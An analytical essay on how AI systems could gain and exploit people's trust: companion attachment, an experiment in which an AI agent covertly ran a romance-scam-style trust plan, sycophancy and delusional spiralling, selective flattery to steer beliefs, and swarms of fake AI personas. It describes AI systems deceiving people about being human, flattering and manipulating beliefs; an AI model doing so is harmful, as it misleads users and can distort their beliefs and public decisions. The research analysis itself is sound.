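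Users can also feel this kind of pressure when the companion uses no tactic. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who stopped talking to his companion for about a day because he worried about what would happen to it if he ever disappeared. Other users have described guilt about deleting an account. Knox and colleagues hypothesize that companions that seem to need protection could reduce people's autonomy, but they leave this for others to test.

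### Slowly built trust, suddenly used

None of this evidence shows a jump in influence. Attachment changed by a few points over weeks, and it levelled off or fell when models became too warm. A jump could still come from providers' control over their companions. Once a company has gained its users' trust, which may take years, it can change every companion's behavior in an afternoon by releasing a new version of the model or adding a line to the instructions the model receives before each conversation.

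Suppose a company's AI companions have five million regular users. For three years the companions never mention elections, so a researcher who measured their political influence each year would find none. Two weeks before a referendum, the company instructs them to bring up the vote and favour one side. If 2 per cent of users vote differently as a result, the measured influence would jump from zero to 100,000 votes. Users' trust in the companions had grown over those three years, but the researcher's measurements didn't cover it.

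Human friendships offer some protection against this because a campaign that wanted to use them would have to recruit each friend separately, and many would refuse or warn the others. A companion provider faces no such obstacle. Even if its builders never planned to use the service this way, a new owner, a government that pressured the company, or an intruder who gained control of the instructions could.

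Companies do change companions overnight. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied what happened after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. They collected 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit community for people with AI partners, surveyed 43 people in close relationships with AI and interviewed 13. Most of the community's members used ChatGPT, so one decision by OpenAI could affect many of these relationships on the same day. Participants found changes by the company more disruptive than the opinions of their friends, their online community or the public.

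But the same study is the best evidence that a sudden attempt to use this trust would fail. The release caused a backlash when people noticed that their companions had changed, and many tried to restore them by writing new instructions or moving them to another company's model. Users also quickly noticed when an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. A provider whose companions all started to recommend the same side in a referendum would probably face screenshots and news stories within hours, and might lose its customers and their trust.

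The people in this study may be unusually watchful, since they belong to communities that discuss their companions in detail. The personality change they noticed is also easy to spot for somebody who talks to the same companion every day. An update that kept the jokes and affection but made companions slightly more favourable to one party would be much harder to detect. Kirk and colleagues found that people can misjudge what a model is doing. Among participants whose model had no memory, those with a warm version were 13 points more inclined to think it remembered them.

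A provider that tried to stay unnoticed would have to accept a smaller effect per conversation, and outsiders might still find the pattern by comparing many users' conversations. A provider could also exploit users' resentment openly by telling them that a new law would force it to change their companions. Users might then direct the kind of anger that followed the GPT-5 release at legislators. This seems a more realistic route to a sudden effect than having companions argue about tax policy, because users would already care about the outcome.

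The size of the possible jump depends on whether trust carries over from one subject to another. Somebody who relies on a companion for comfort may ignore its view of a referendum, and Jones and colleagues found that people quickly stop trusting an assistant once they can see that it is wrong. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. After several weeks of ordinary conversation, the companions of a randomly chosen half of the participants would start to argue for a policy, while people with no history with the model would hear the same arguments from it. If both groups moved by 10 points, the relationship would have added nothing, but if the companion users moved by 20, it would have given the provider extra influence that no single-session experiment could have measured.

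## How trust is turned into compliance in automated romance scams

In romance-baiting scams, a criminal poses as a friend or romantic partner online for weeks or months to gain a stranger's trust, then steers the victim into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed people who had worked in these scams and then tested whether an AI could play the friend. Theirs is one of the few controlled experiments in which an AI pursued a hidden goal with the same person over several days. Unlike users of AI companions, the participants thought they were talking to a human.

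### Who does the work

The researchers divide the scam into three stages. Operators first message large numbers of strangers, often pretending to have the wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. They then message the rest every day to build trust, inventing a life story and gradually mentioning their success as investors. In the last stage, extraction, senior staff take over. They show the victim false profits on a fake trading platform and press for larger and larger sums.

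Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, mostly in Southeast Asia. Crime syndicates there hold many of their workers in compounds and threaten them with violence if they miss quotas. Of the 145, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking, and the other 30 included managers and money launderers. The researchers used insiders' accounts and staffing data to reconstruct one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, and found that 87 per cent of its staff, or about 260 people, worked on contacting victims and building trust. The other 40 or so handled extracting money from victims, management, money laundering and technical work. The paper's abstract applies the 87 per cent to scam labour in general, but other divisions may have a different split.

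All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024, when the researchers began asking about AI, said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish their messages and draft replies. A minority described trials in which one worker used AI to keep up several conversations at once. No one reported AI handling the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was that trafficked workers still cost less than a model.

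### A week with two partners

In the experiment, 22 people, mostly from a university community, chatted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days. They had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each, and thought the study was about how people form relationships online. One partner was a person from the first author's university who had six hours of training and did this as part of their regular work. The other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which participants learned only when the study ended. Both partners followed a seven-day plan adapted from scammers' playbooks, but kept the relationship platonic.

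The agent stored a summary of each day's conversation and had a plan for the next day's. It waited before replying, as a busy person would, and sometimes wrote first after a long silence. It also made mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name, but an ordinary apology was enough to resolve them.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46 per cent complied with the AI, compared with 18 per cent with the human. Participants then filled in three standard trust questionnaires about each partner. Overall trust was higher for the AI (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would appear less than once in a hundred such studies if people trusted both partners equally). The gap was clearest for emotional trust. The AI also scored higher on reliability, but that difference could be due to chance.

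Participants also sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the AI, so it may have won more trust partly by giving people more attention, much as the AI in the contest with expert debaters seems to have won by supplying more facts. An automated scam would also give people more attention than a human scammer would, but the difference would probably be smaller, because a scammer with a strict quota has more reason to keep chatting than a university employee.

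### Ten people and four people

The compliance figures correspond to about ten people out of 22 for the AI and four for the human. With so few participants, the true rate could plausibly be from 27 to 65 per cent for the AI and from 7 to 39 per cent for the human. If the two results came from separate groups of 22, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from about zero to 50 percentage points. If one more person had refused the AI and one more had agreed to the human's request, the figures would have been 41 and 23 per cent.

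In fact, every participant received both requests, so the proper test looks only at people who installed one app and not the other. Its result depends on how many installed both:

| People who installed both apps | Installed only the AI's | Installed only the human's | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

Gressel and colleagues describe the AI's compliance rate as significantly higher than the human's. The difference is significant at the usual 0.05 level only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's.

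The difference may also come mostly from the requests rather than the partners. The AI always recommended a productivity app and the human always recommended a puzzle app, each with a different pretext. If people find productivity apps more useful, more of them would have complied with the AI anyway, and a larger study with the same apps would have the same flaw. Swapping the apps for half of the participants would have avoided this problem.

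The experiment also can't show how much a week of building trust contributed to compliance, because nobody received the same request from a stranger. Perhaps eight of the ten would have installed a free productivity app no matter who suggested it. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings, and Gressel and colleagues caution that their compliance rates don't predict financial losses.

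The researchers argue that their participants were probably better with technology than typical victims, so an AI might do even better against more vulnerable people. That is plausible, but these participants had met both partners through a university study and had little reason to suspect a crime. They had also agreed to chat every day, whereas most real targets never reply to the first message. Another ten people dropped out after enrolling, which the researchers attribute to lack of time or interest.

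Gressel and colleagues published the same results at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, and nobody appears to have replicated them or run a larger study. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) nevertheless treats them as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators at building trust and gaining compliance. The experiment doesn't support this, because its human partners weren't scammers. The original paper concludes more cautiously that AI "may match humans" in building emotional trust. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) studies whether models will run an online marketplace scam, but its buyers are also models, so it can't show how people would respond.

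### When conversation becomes cheap

Automation could cause a jump in fraud even if AI were worse than human scammers at each conversation. Suppose a syndicate pursues 10,000 people a year and 1 per cent of them, or 100 people, lose money. If AI cut the cost of each attempt by nine tenths, the same budget would pay for 100,000 attempts. Even if only 0.5 per cent succeeded, there would be 500 victims. An experiment comparing the AI with a human scammer would find the AI half as effective, but would not measure the fivefold rise in victims.

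Cheap conversation also changes who is worth pursuing. An attempt pays for itself when

chance of success × money the victim would lose > cost of the attempt

If each attempt costs $200 in labour and succeeds 1 per cent of the time, it makes sense for scammers to pursue only people who could lose more than $20,000. At $20 per attempt and the same success rate, anybody who could lose more than $2,000 becomes a target. Labour costs now protect people without much money, because scammers drop them early on.

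Scam compounds could switch to AI quickly once it became cheaper than trafficked labour. If its price halved every year, the first few halvings might change little, and the next could make it worthwhile to automate whole compounds. But Gressel and colleagues expect a gradual shift, and say that automation of contact and early trust-building has already increased. A compound can also combine AI with human labour, using fewer workers who each handle more conversations.

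Extraction would remain a bottleneck, because insiders said syndicates trust only their most skilled staff with it. If the Myanmar division automated contact and trust-building and dismissed those workers, its costs would fall, but the remaining 40 people could handle no more victims than before. If it retrained those workers for extraction instead of dismissing them, it could handle at most about 7.7 times as many victims (1 ÷ 0.13). The real figure would probably be far lower, since some of the 40 do other jobs that would also need more staff.

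A larger jump in risk would therefore require AI to take over extraction as well. Gressel and colleagues think humans will probably keep handling this stage, partly because a mistake can waste weeks of trust-building. But if trust-building cost almost nothing, syndicates could afford to let an AI fail often.

### AI in the loss figures

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the best official figures for reported losses, based on complaints to the agency's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The last row below is calculated from the other two.

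| Romance and confidence scams | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 17,823 | 17,910 | 23,159 |
| Losses | $653 million | $672 million | $929 million |
| Loss per complaint | $36,600 | $37,500 | $40,100 |

After barely changing in 2024, complaints rose by 29 per cent in 2025 and losses by 38 per cent, so most of the extra loss came from more complaints rather than larger losses per complaint. Many romance-baiting cases are probably counted as cryptocurrency investment fraud instead, because that is how the victims lose their money. In that category, complaints rose by 48 per cent and losses by 25 per cent, to $7.2 billion, so the average loss fell by about 16 per cent.

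One would expect this if cheaper conversations let scammers pursue people with less to lose, but it is weak evidence that AI was responsible. Victims with small losses may have become more likely to report them. Complaints about criminals impersonating government officials nearly doubled in the same year, though fewer than 1 per cent of them mentioned AI.

The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 per cent of all reported losses. For romance scams the figure was $19 million, about 2 per cent. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* notes that the FBI's report had not counted such complaints separately before, so there are no earlier figures to compare them with.

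These figures probably understate AI's role a great deal. Less than 3 per cent of romance complaints mentioned AI, yet every insider who discussed AI with Gressel and colleagues said workers used it daily. Victims usually can't tell who or what wrote a message, and the FBI acknowledges that many don't realise AI was involved. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), which analyses messaging scams posted on Reddit, also can't separate human from AI text or estimate how much AI contributed. If AI-related losses double in next year's report, the increase may only mean that victims have become better at recognising AI.

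### What would still hold the scams back

Even if conversation becomes cheap, criminals still have to collect the money. In 2025, the FBI worked with banks to try to stop $1.16 billion in fraudulent transfers and froze 58 per cent of it. Such freezes have mostly involved business payments, and cryptocurrency is harder, though not impossible, to recover. WMAR's *You're on a hit list* reports that an American task force seized 500 fake investment websites and restrained more than $700 million in stolen cryptocurrency. Syndicates also have to pay for accounts, websites and people to launder the proceeds, and cheaper conversation does little to reduce those costs.

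Police can also warn victims while a scam is under way. The FBI did this for 3,780 people in 2025, of whom 78 per cent hadn't realised they were being scammed. It estimates that the warnings saved $226 million, about 3 per cent of that year's reported losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud. Finding and contacting victims takes FBI agents' time, so a tenfold rise in scams would overwhelm this effort unless the FBI automated part of it. Raids would also be less useful against automated scams, because scammers wouldn't need guarded compounds to run the software.

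Filters that check individual messages have so far offered little protection. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, and none correctly identified any of them, though one filter caught nearly 98 per cent of simulated tax scams. Trust-building messages are friendly and supportive, so any single message contains little for a filter to detect.

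Growing suspicion of strangers might limit the scams more. If syndicates sent ten times as many opening messages but the reply rate fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500, they would start only twice as many conversations. Nobody knows how quickly the reply rate would fall, and honest strangers would get fewer replies too.

Suspicion may not help much once a conversation has begun. Some participants in the experiment briefly suspected that their partner was an AI, but nearly all of them decided it was human. When the researchers later revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It could also mean that an early warning would have helped people notice the signs. A future study could test this by warning half of the participants on the first day.

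Defenders can automate conversations too. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that poses as a victim and keeps scammers talking so that researchers can study their tactics. Such decoys could also waste weeks of a human scammer's labour, but only a little of an automated scammer's computing time.

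## Sycophancy and the trust it earns

While an automated scammer has to invent a trustworthy persona, an ordinary assistant may gain people's trust just by agreeing with them, without anybody planning it. That trust would matter for persuasion only if it made people follow the assistant on other subjects, and there is less evidence for that than there is that people like agreement.

### Why training rewards agreement

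Companies train their assistants partly on human approval. People compare replies or click a thumbs-up, and the company uses their choices to train a separate preference model to predict how much people will like a reply. The assistant then learns to write replies that the preference model scores highly.

Suppose a man asks an assistant whether he was right to skip his sister's wedding over an old quarrel. One reply takes his side, and another says she was probably hurt and suggests calling her. If 55 of 100 raters prefer the first reply, the preference model will score it slightly higher. An assistant trained hard on that score may then take the user's side almost every time, even though only a slight majority of raters preferred that reply.

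Ratings are also collected too early. In the month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots, Kirk and colleagues found that short-term preferences, like those typically used in training, overstated how much people would later approve of a warm model.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's assistant Claude, found that real users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. The researchers then tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models had the same bias. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to choose among the answers. The share of harmful answers it chose changed little when it had more to choose from. The preference model therefore didn't correct the problem, but it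 was less biased than the raw feedback, perhaps because Anthropic had trained it to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

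OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, in a passage quoted by the software blogger Willison. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published specification for its models already had a section on avoiding sycophancy. Training may not have been the only cause. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions before and after the rollback, and to have found differences that could have contributed.

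Sycophancy can therefore rise for a whole user base within days, without a larger model. Willison notes that OpenAI had made five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o since its launch, and each could have changed the model's behaviour for everyone at once. But OpenAI's account covers only the model's behaviour. Users' beliefs and actions may not have changed as much as the flattery did, and three days is a short time to build trust.

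### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the main experiments on how sycophancy affects people. The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. They chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from cases where the community had decided that the poster had. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these cases. When users described harmful actions, such as lying about having sent documents, 47 per cent of the replies that took a clear position endorsed the action.

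The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, according to their earlier preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so the rates don't describe 2026 models. The rates do show that the problem went beyond one faulty update, because the version of GPT-4o tested dates from November 2024, well before the one OpenAI withdrew.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were at fault. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives for eight turns with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat each person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with the agreeing version, on scales from 1 to 7.

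| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own quarrels, perhaps because they already had firm views about them. In that experiment, people who talked to the agreeing model trusted its competence 8 per cent more and its integrity 9 per cent more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

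None of the experiments had a neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The experiments therefore compare a model that approves of people with one that condemns them. Some of the gap in trust may come from annoyance at the critical model, and an even-handed adviser might have earned as much trust as the flattering one.

The second experiment also weakens the case for a link between trust and influence. The researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its agreement affected them just as much. Perceived objectivity predicted influence better than trust did, with agreement having more effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. However, the researchers measured this impression instead of assigning it at random, so something else about these people could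 explain the result.

### A loop that can run away

A single agreeable reply can start a cycle that strengthens a user's belief. Suppose a woman half suspects that her neighbours are spying on her. She mentions it to a chatbot, which points out that their new camera faces her gate. She becomes more suspicious and says so, and the chatbot finds another detail that fits. People call the extreme form of this "delusional spiralling".

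Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of the process. In their model, a question has two possible answers, and the user starts out 50 per cent sure of each. In the example, the truth is that nobody is spying. Each round then has three steps:

1. The user states one of the answers. If she is 70 per cent sure of spying, she says "spying" with probability 0.7.
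2. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence. Each points to the truth with probability 0.6 and to the falsehood with probability 0.4. With probability π, the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the answer she just gave, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
3. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is always honest.

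Because she thinks each message is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if it points to the truth, every message that supports spying multiplies her odds by 1.5, and every message against it divides them by 1.5. If the messages for spying outnumber those against by n, her odds are

1.5ⁿ to 1

A lead of one message makes her 60 per cent sure, a lead of two makes her 69 per cent sure, and a lead of 12 takes her past 99 per cent. If q is her current belief in the falsehood, the next message will support it with probability

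π × q + (1 − π) × 0.4

Suppose the chatbot is sycophantic half the time. At the start, this formula gives 0.45, so the conversation tends to lead her back to the truth. But if chance gives the falsehood a lead of two messages, the probability rises to about 0.55, and the conversation tends to lead her further away. The balance tips where the formula equals one half, which is at

q = 0.4 + 0.1 ÷ π

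The table applies these rules to different rates of sycophancy. The last column shows the share of users who would ever become 99 per cent sure of the falsehood if the conversation could continue indefinitely.

| How often the chatbot is sycophantic | Belief at which the loop starts to run away | Users who end up 99% sure of the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Never | none | 0.8% |
| 20% | 90% | 9% |
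| 50% | 60% | 31% |
| 80% | 52.5% | 44% |
| Always | 50% | 50% |

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate of sycophancy. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic only 10 per cent of the time produced significantly more spirals than an honest one. They cite earlier measurements that put current models at 50 to 70 per cent, though rates measured on test questions may not match the rate in a long private conversation.

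A single user can change suddenly, because small accidents early on decide whether she becomes deluded, but the change across a population is gradual. In the table, the share of deluded users rises steadily with sycophancy, with no threshold at which it jumps. A company that made its model slightly more agreeable with each update should therefore expect slightly more spirals each time. An update like the one in April 2025 could still cause a jump, by raising sycophancy by several rows of the table for everyone at once.

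The loop tends to die out when the user sees enough honest evidence. If the chatbot is sycophantic less than about one time in six, its messages tend to move the user toward the truth whatever they currently believe, and only an unlucky run of messages can mislead them. Outside sources help in the same way. If the woman also reads one independent report for every message from a chatbot that is sycophantic half the time, the tipping point rises from 60 to 80 per cent. Somebody who has stopped talking to friends and reads only the chatbot's messages loses this protection.

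### Honest chatbots and warned users

If the chatbot is sycophantic half the time, preventing it from inventing evidence raises the tipping point from 60 to about 92 per cent and cuts the share of users who end up deluded from 31 to about 6 per cent. The chatbot can still often mislead users by choosing which true facts to present, because with two to choose from, at least one supports the falsehood 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²).

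Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often. Spirals were much rarer for this user. They were still more common than with an honest chatbot when the sycophancy rate was between 10 and 50 per cent, but at higher rates the user easily detected the sycophancy and stopped listening. A chatbot limited to true facts caused more spirals in this user than one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

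Real users don't always draw the right conclusion either. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. On ChatGPT's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. At one point he suspected that the chatbot was just agreeing with him, but he kept spiralling.

They argue that if even a perfectly rational user can spiral, real people will be at least as vulnerable. That is uncertain, because the user in their basic model reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is honest, and treats every message as new evidence. A real person may be less vulnerable if she notices that the chatbot is repeating itself, gets bored, or asks someone else. But she may also reason less well than the model assumes and want the story to be true. The model shows that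 a person can spiral without being stupid or ill, but its percentages aren't forecasts.

### How often it happens

Chandra and colleagues report that a support group, the Human Line Project, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling. They also cite press reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths. These counts can't give a rate, because they include only cases that someone noticed and nobody knows how many similar users came to no harm.

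Sharma and colleagues provide a better denominator, having analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations, and the researchers saw only summaries of groups of similar ones. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several kinds of risk.

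The study found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. This category includes both confirming delusions and presenting made-up information, so the rate for delusions alone must be lower. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, such as acting on it. At 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean 76,000 conversations with a severe risk.

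These are rates per conversation, and the rate per person could be very different. If the severe cases were spread evenly, about 18 per cent of people who have five conversations a week, or about 260 a year, would have at least one severe case in a year. If they were concentrated among a few people who return to the same delusion every day, almost nobody else would have one. Sharma and colleagues could not follow users from one conversation to the next, so they can't say which is closer to the truth.

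The study does support the idea of a loop. In conversations with at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's view of reality, the risk came most often from the model agreeing with the user and rarely from it making things up. In most groups of these conversations, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. In one group, users began with vague suspicions and ended with elaborate stories of persecution, while Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". Even users who had adopted a false belief gave a thumbs-up more often than average, which suggests that many of them didn't realize the belief was false. Users who regretted sending messages Claude had written gave lower ratings.

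The ratings also have limits. More than 95 per cent of the AI's labels were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a one-level error can mean confusing "moderate" with "severe". The data come from one company's users, and Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ considerably between assistants.

The researchers rated more than 500,000 conversations on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risks rose, most sharply around June 2025. Part of the rise came from users discussing personal matters more often, but the share also rose within those subjects. New models came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to confide, or different people may have started leaving feedback. The researchers could not separate these causes, so the rise is weak evidence that the models themselves became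 more sycophantic.

### Whose goal does it serve?

The strongest reason to doubt that sycophancy belongs in a discussion of persuasion is that it strengthens the views people already lean towards, whatever those are. In the model of spiralling, a chatbot that always agrees leaves half of its users certain of the truth and the other half certain of the falsehood. Their average belief stays at 50 per cent, so an ordinary persuasion experiment would find no effect, even though every user had become an extremist. This is harmful, but it would not help anyone win a referendum because it does not move people towards a chosen side.

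Sycophancy can even hinder persuasion. *Beyond One-Way Influence* recruited 266 Americans and instructed GPT-4o to argue against each person's view. After at least ten minutes of debate, the model had moved 1.2 points towards the person on a five-point scale, or 1.5 points if it knew personal details about them. People's opinions changed barely more than those of a control group that only read a statement. In 89 of 166 debates, the two sides moved closer mainly because the model gave way, and in 36 mainly because the person did. The study was too small to rule out modest effects on people, and much larger political experiments have found them. Still, an operator who wants to steer people would have little use for a model that gives up its position when those people push back.

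A patient operator could get around this by choosing when to agree. Take the chatbot that is sycophantic half the time, but let it flatter the user only when she states the falsehood and answer honestly when she states the truth. The next message then supports the falsehood with probability

0.4 + 0.6 × π × q

With π at 0.5, this is 0.55 even at the start. The tipping point falls from 60 to 33 per cent, and about 75 per cent of users, rather than 31 per cent, end up convinced of the falsehood. The chatbot never contradicts her more than an honest one would, so she has little reason to feel pushed. This is only a calculation, but it shows that sycophancy can serve someone else's goal if that person decides which beliefs to encourage.

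The operator could also use the trust that agreement earns to steer people later. As with companions, this works only if trust carries over to other subjects. Cheng and colleagues found that agreement raises trust, but they didn't test whether people then followed the model on another subject. They also found that an AI's agreement affected people equally despite lower trust, and in Jones and colleagues' quizzes, a good record raised trust very little. Both results give reason to doubt that the strategy would work. Kirk and colleagues' unpublished influence data may help answer the question, though their warm models were also more sycophantic.

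Researchers could adapt the test outlined for companions by randomly assigning people an agreeable, even-handed or critical assistant for weeks before it argues for a policy. Selective agreement is easier to look for, because a tester could give a model thousands of pairs of opposite opinions and count how often it agrees with each side. A model that only flatters users would agree with both sides about equally, while one that somebody had set up to steer people would favour one side.

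## Coordinated influence by many AI personas

Someone who runs many AI personas can make it look as if everyone around a user agrees on something, whereas a sycophantic assistant can make her surer of what she already thinks. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they say, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Older bot networks mostly repeated the same messages on a fixed schedule. According to the paper, the harms it describes depend on how platforms and their business models reward coordinated messages.

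### From invented neighbours to an invented majority

Suppose a bus company wants a town to reject a new tram line, so it pays someone to run 60 AI personas on the town's online forum, including a nurse, a retired driver and a father of three. For months they chat about football and bin collections, and each remembers what it has said, so a suspicious reader who looks up their old posts finds nothing odd. Researchers have already maintained personas like these on a small scale, running more than 30 covert AI accounts on Reddit for about four months. Schroeder and colleagues say one adversary could run thousands, but this is still a forecast.

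The personas then spread across groups for parents, cyclists and shopkeepers, and learn what each group cares about. Schroeder and colleagues cite earlier work on systems that map social networks and win followers in receptive communities, but they don't name any influence operation that has worked this way.

If complaints about cost get more replies than complaints about noise, all 60 personas can switch to cost the same evening. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms may run millions of small experiments like this and copy the winning messages. This seems to overestimate how much a swarm could learn, because replies are a poor guide to votes and small differences in reply rates are hard to detect. To tell a reply rate of 1 per cent from one of 1.1 per cent, an operator needs roughly 160,000 readers for each message, so a million such comparisons would take more than 300 billion views.

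Once the personas have settled in, they start posting against the tram, each giving different reasons, and like one another's posts. A resident who sees cyclists, parents and shopkeepers all objecting may conclude that the town opposes it. This false appearance that many independent people agree is called synthetic consensus. Schroeder and colleagues state that citizens then change their opinions "according to peer norms more than evidence", but they report no test in which AI personas had this effect. The rest of the argument depends heavily on this forecast.

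A swarm can also influence what later AI models say. If it fills the web with posts about the tram's supposed failures, developers may collect them as training data, and models trained on them may repeat the claims. Schroeder and colleagues call this "LLM grooming" and think a pro-Kremlin network known as Pravda is already trying it. Its articles are duplicated across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few human visitors, which suggests that they are meant for the programs that gather text for AI companies. That purpose is an inference, and the websites' existence doesn't show how much any model has learned from them.

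Some uses of a swarm don't require changing anyone's mind. For example, thousands of personas could send tailored abuse to one journalist to drive her out of public life, and she might leave before the platform works out that the anger is fake.

### Why sixty voices differ from sixty messages

If one neighbour gives a resident ten arguments against the tram, she can judge each argument. If ten neighbours oppose it, she also learns that ten people looked at the question and reached the same answer. Suppose she starts out undecided about whether the tram is a bad idea, and thinks each neighbour has a 60 per cent chance of being right. As in the model of delusional spiralling, every independent opinion multiplies her odds by 1.5. After ten that agree, her odds are

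1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1

so she is about 98 per cent sure. If one person wrote all ten opinions, they should count as one at most, which would leave her 60 per cent sure. If the bus company would have paid for them whether or not the tram was a good idea, they should leave her undecided. She has made no mistake in her reasoning except to believe that the neighbours are separate people.

Hidden dependence also spoils the "wisdom of crowds", in which the average of many people's guesses beats an expert. If each guess typically misses by σ, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the average of n guesses typically misses by

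σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Suppose 100 residents guess what the tram will cost and each is typically off by 20 million pounds. If their errors are independent, the average guess is off by about 2 million. If reading the same personas gives their errors a correlation of 0.1, the average is off by 6.6 million, and adding more residents could not bring it below 6.3 million.

People can protect themselves by becoming suspicious, but they then discount real opinions too. If the resident thinks that half of the accounts on the forum are fake and that every fake account opposes the tram, ten objections make her only 79 per cent sure, even if all ten come from real neighbours. Schroeder and colleagues think some operators may welcome exposure because it makes people doubt genuine agreement.

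### How a minority can tip a group

A swarm might cause a real jump if a group resisted a minority until it reached a certain size and then gave way. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, produced this effect in the laboratory. They divided 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired people at random and showed both partners the same picture of a face. Each partner typed a name for it, and they earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name.

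The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, an average of 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name by the end. Where confederates made up 25 to 27 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of the others adopted it, and at 31 per cent everybody did. One group that adopted the new name had only one more confederate than a group that did not.

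Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which people use whichever name they have met most often in recent rounds. In a simplified version, if C is the share of confederates, the share of people who use the new name in the next round is

C + (1 − C) × s

where s is the chance that an ordinary participant met the new name in more than half of the last 12 rounds, with ties counting as half. When 20 per cent are confederates, few participants meet the new name that often, and its use levels off at about 21 per cent. When 25 per cent are confederates, enough people switch to make the name more common, which makes others switch, and the process continues until nearly everyone uses it. The tipping point in this version is about 24 per cent, close to the 24.3 per cent that the researchers' own simulations give for large groups.

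For personas to make up a quarter of a group, an operator needs one for every three real people. That means 100 personas on a forum with 300 regular users, but ten million on a platform with 30 million. The operator could use fewer if the personas posted more than real people do, since the model depends on how often people see a view. However, very active accounts would also be easier to notice.

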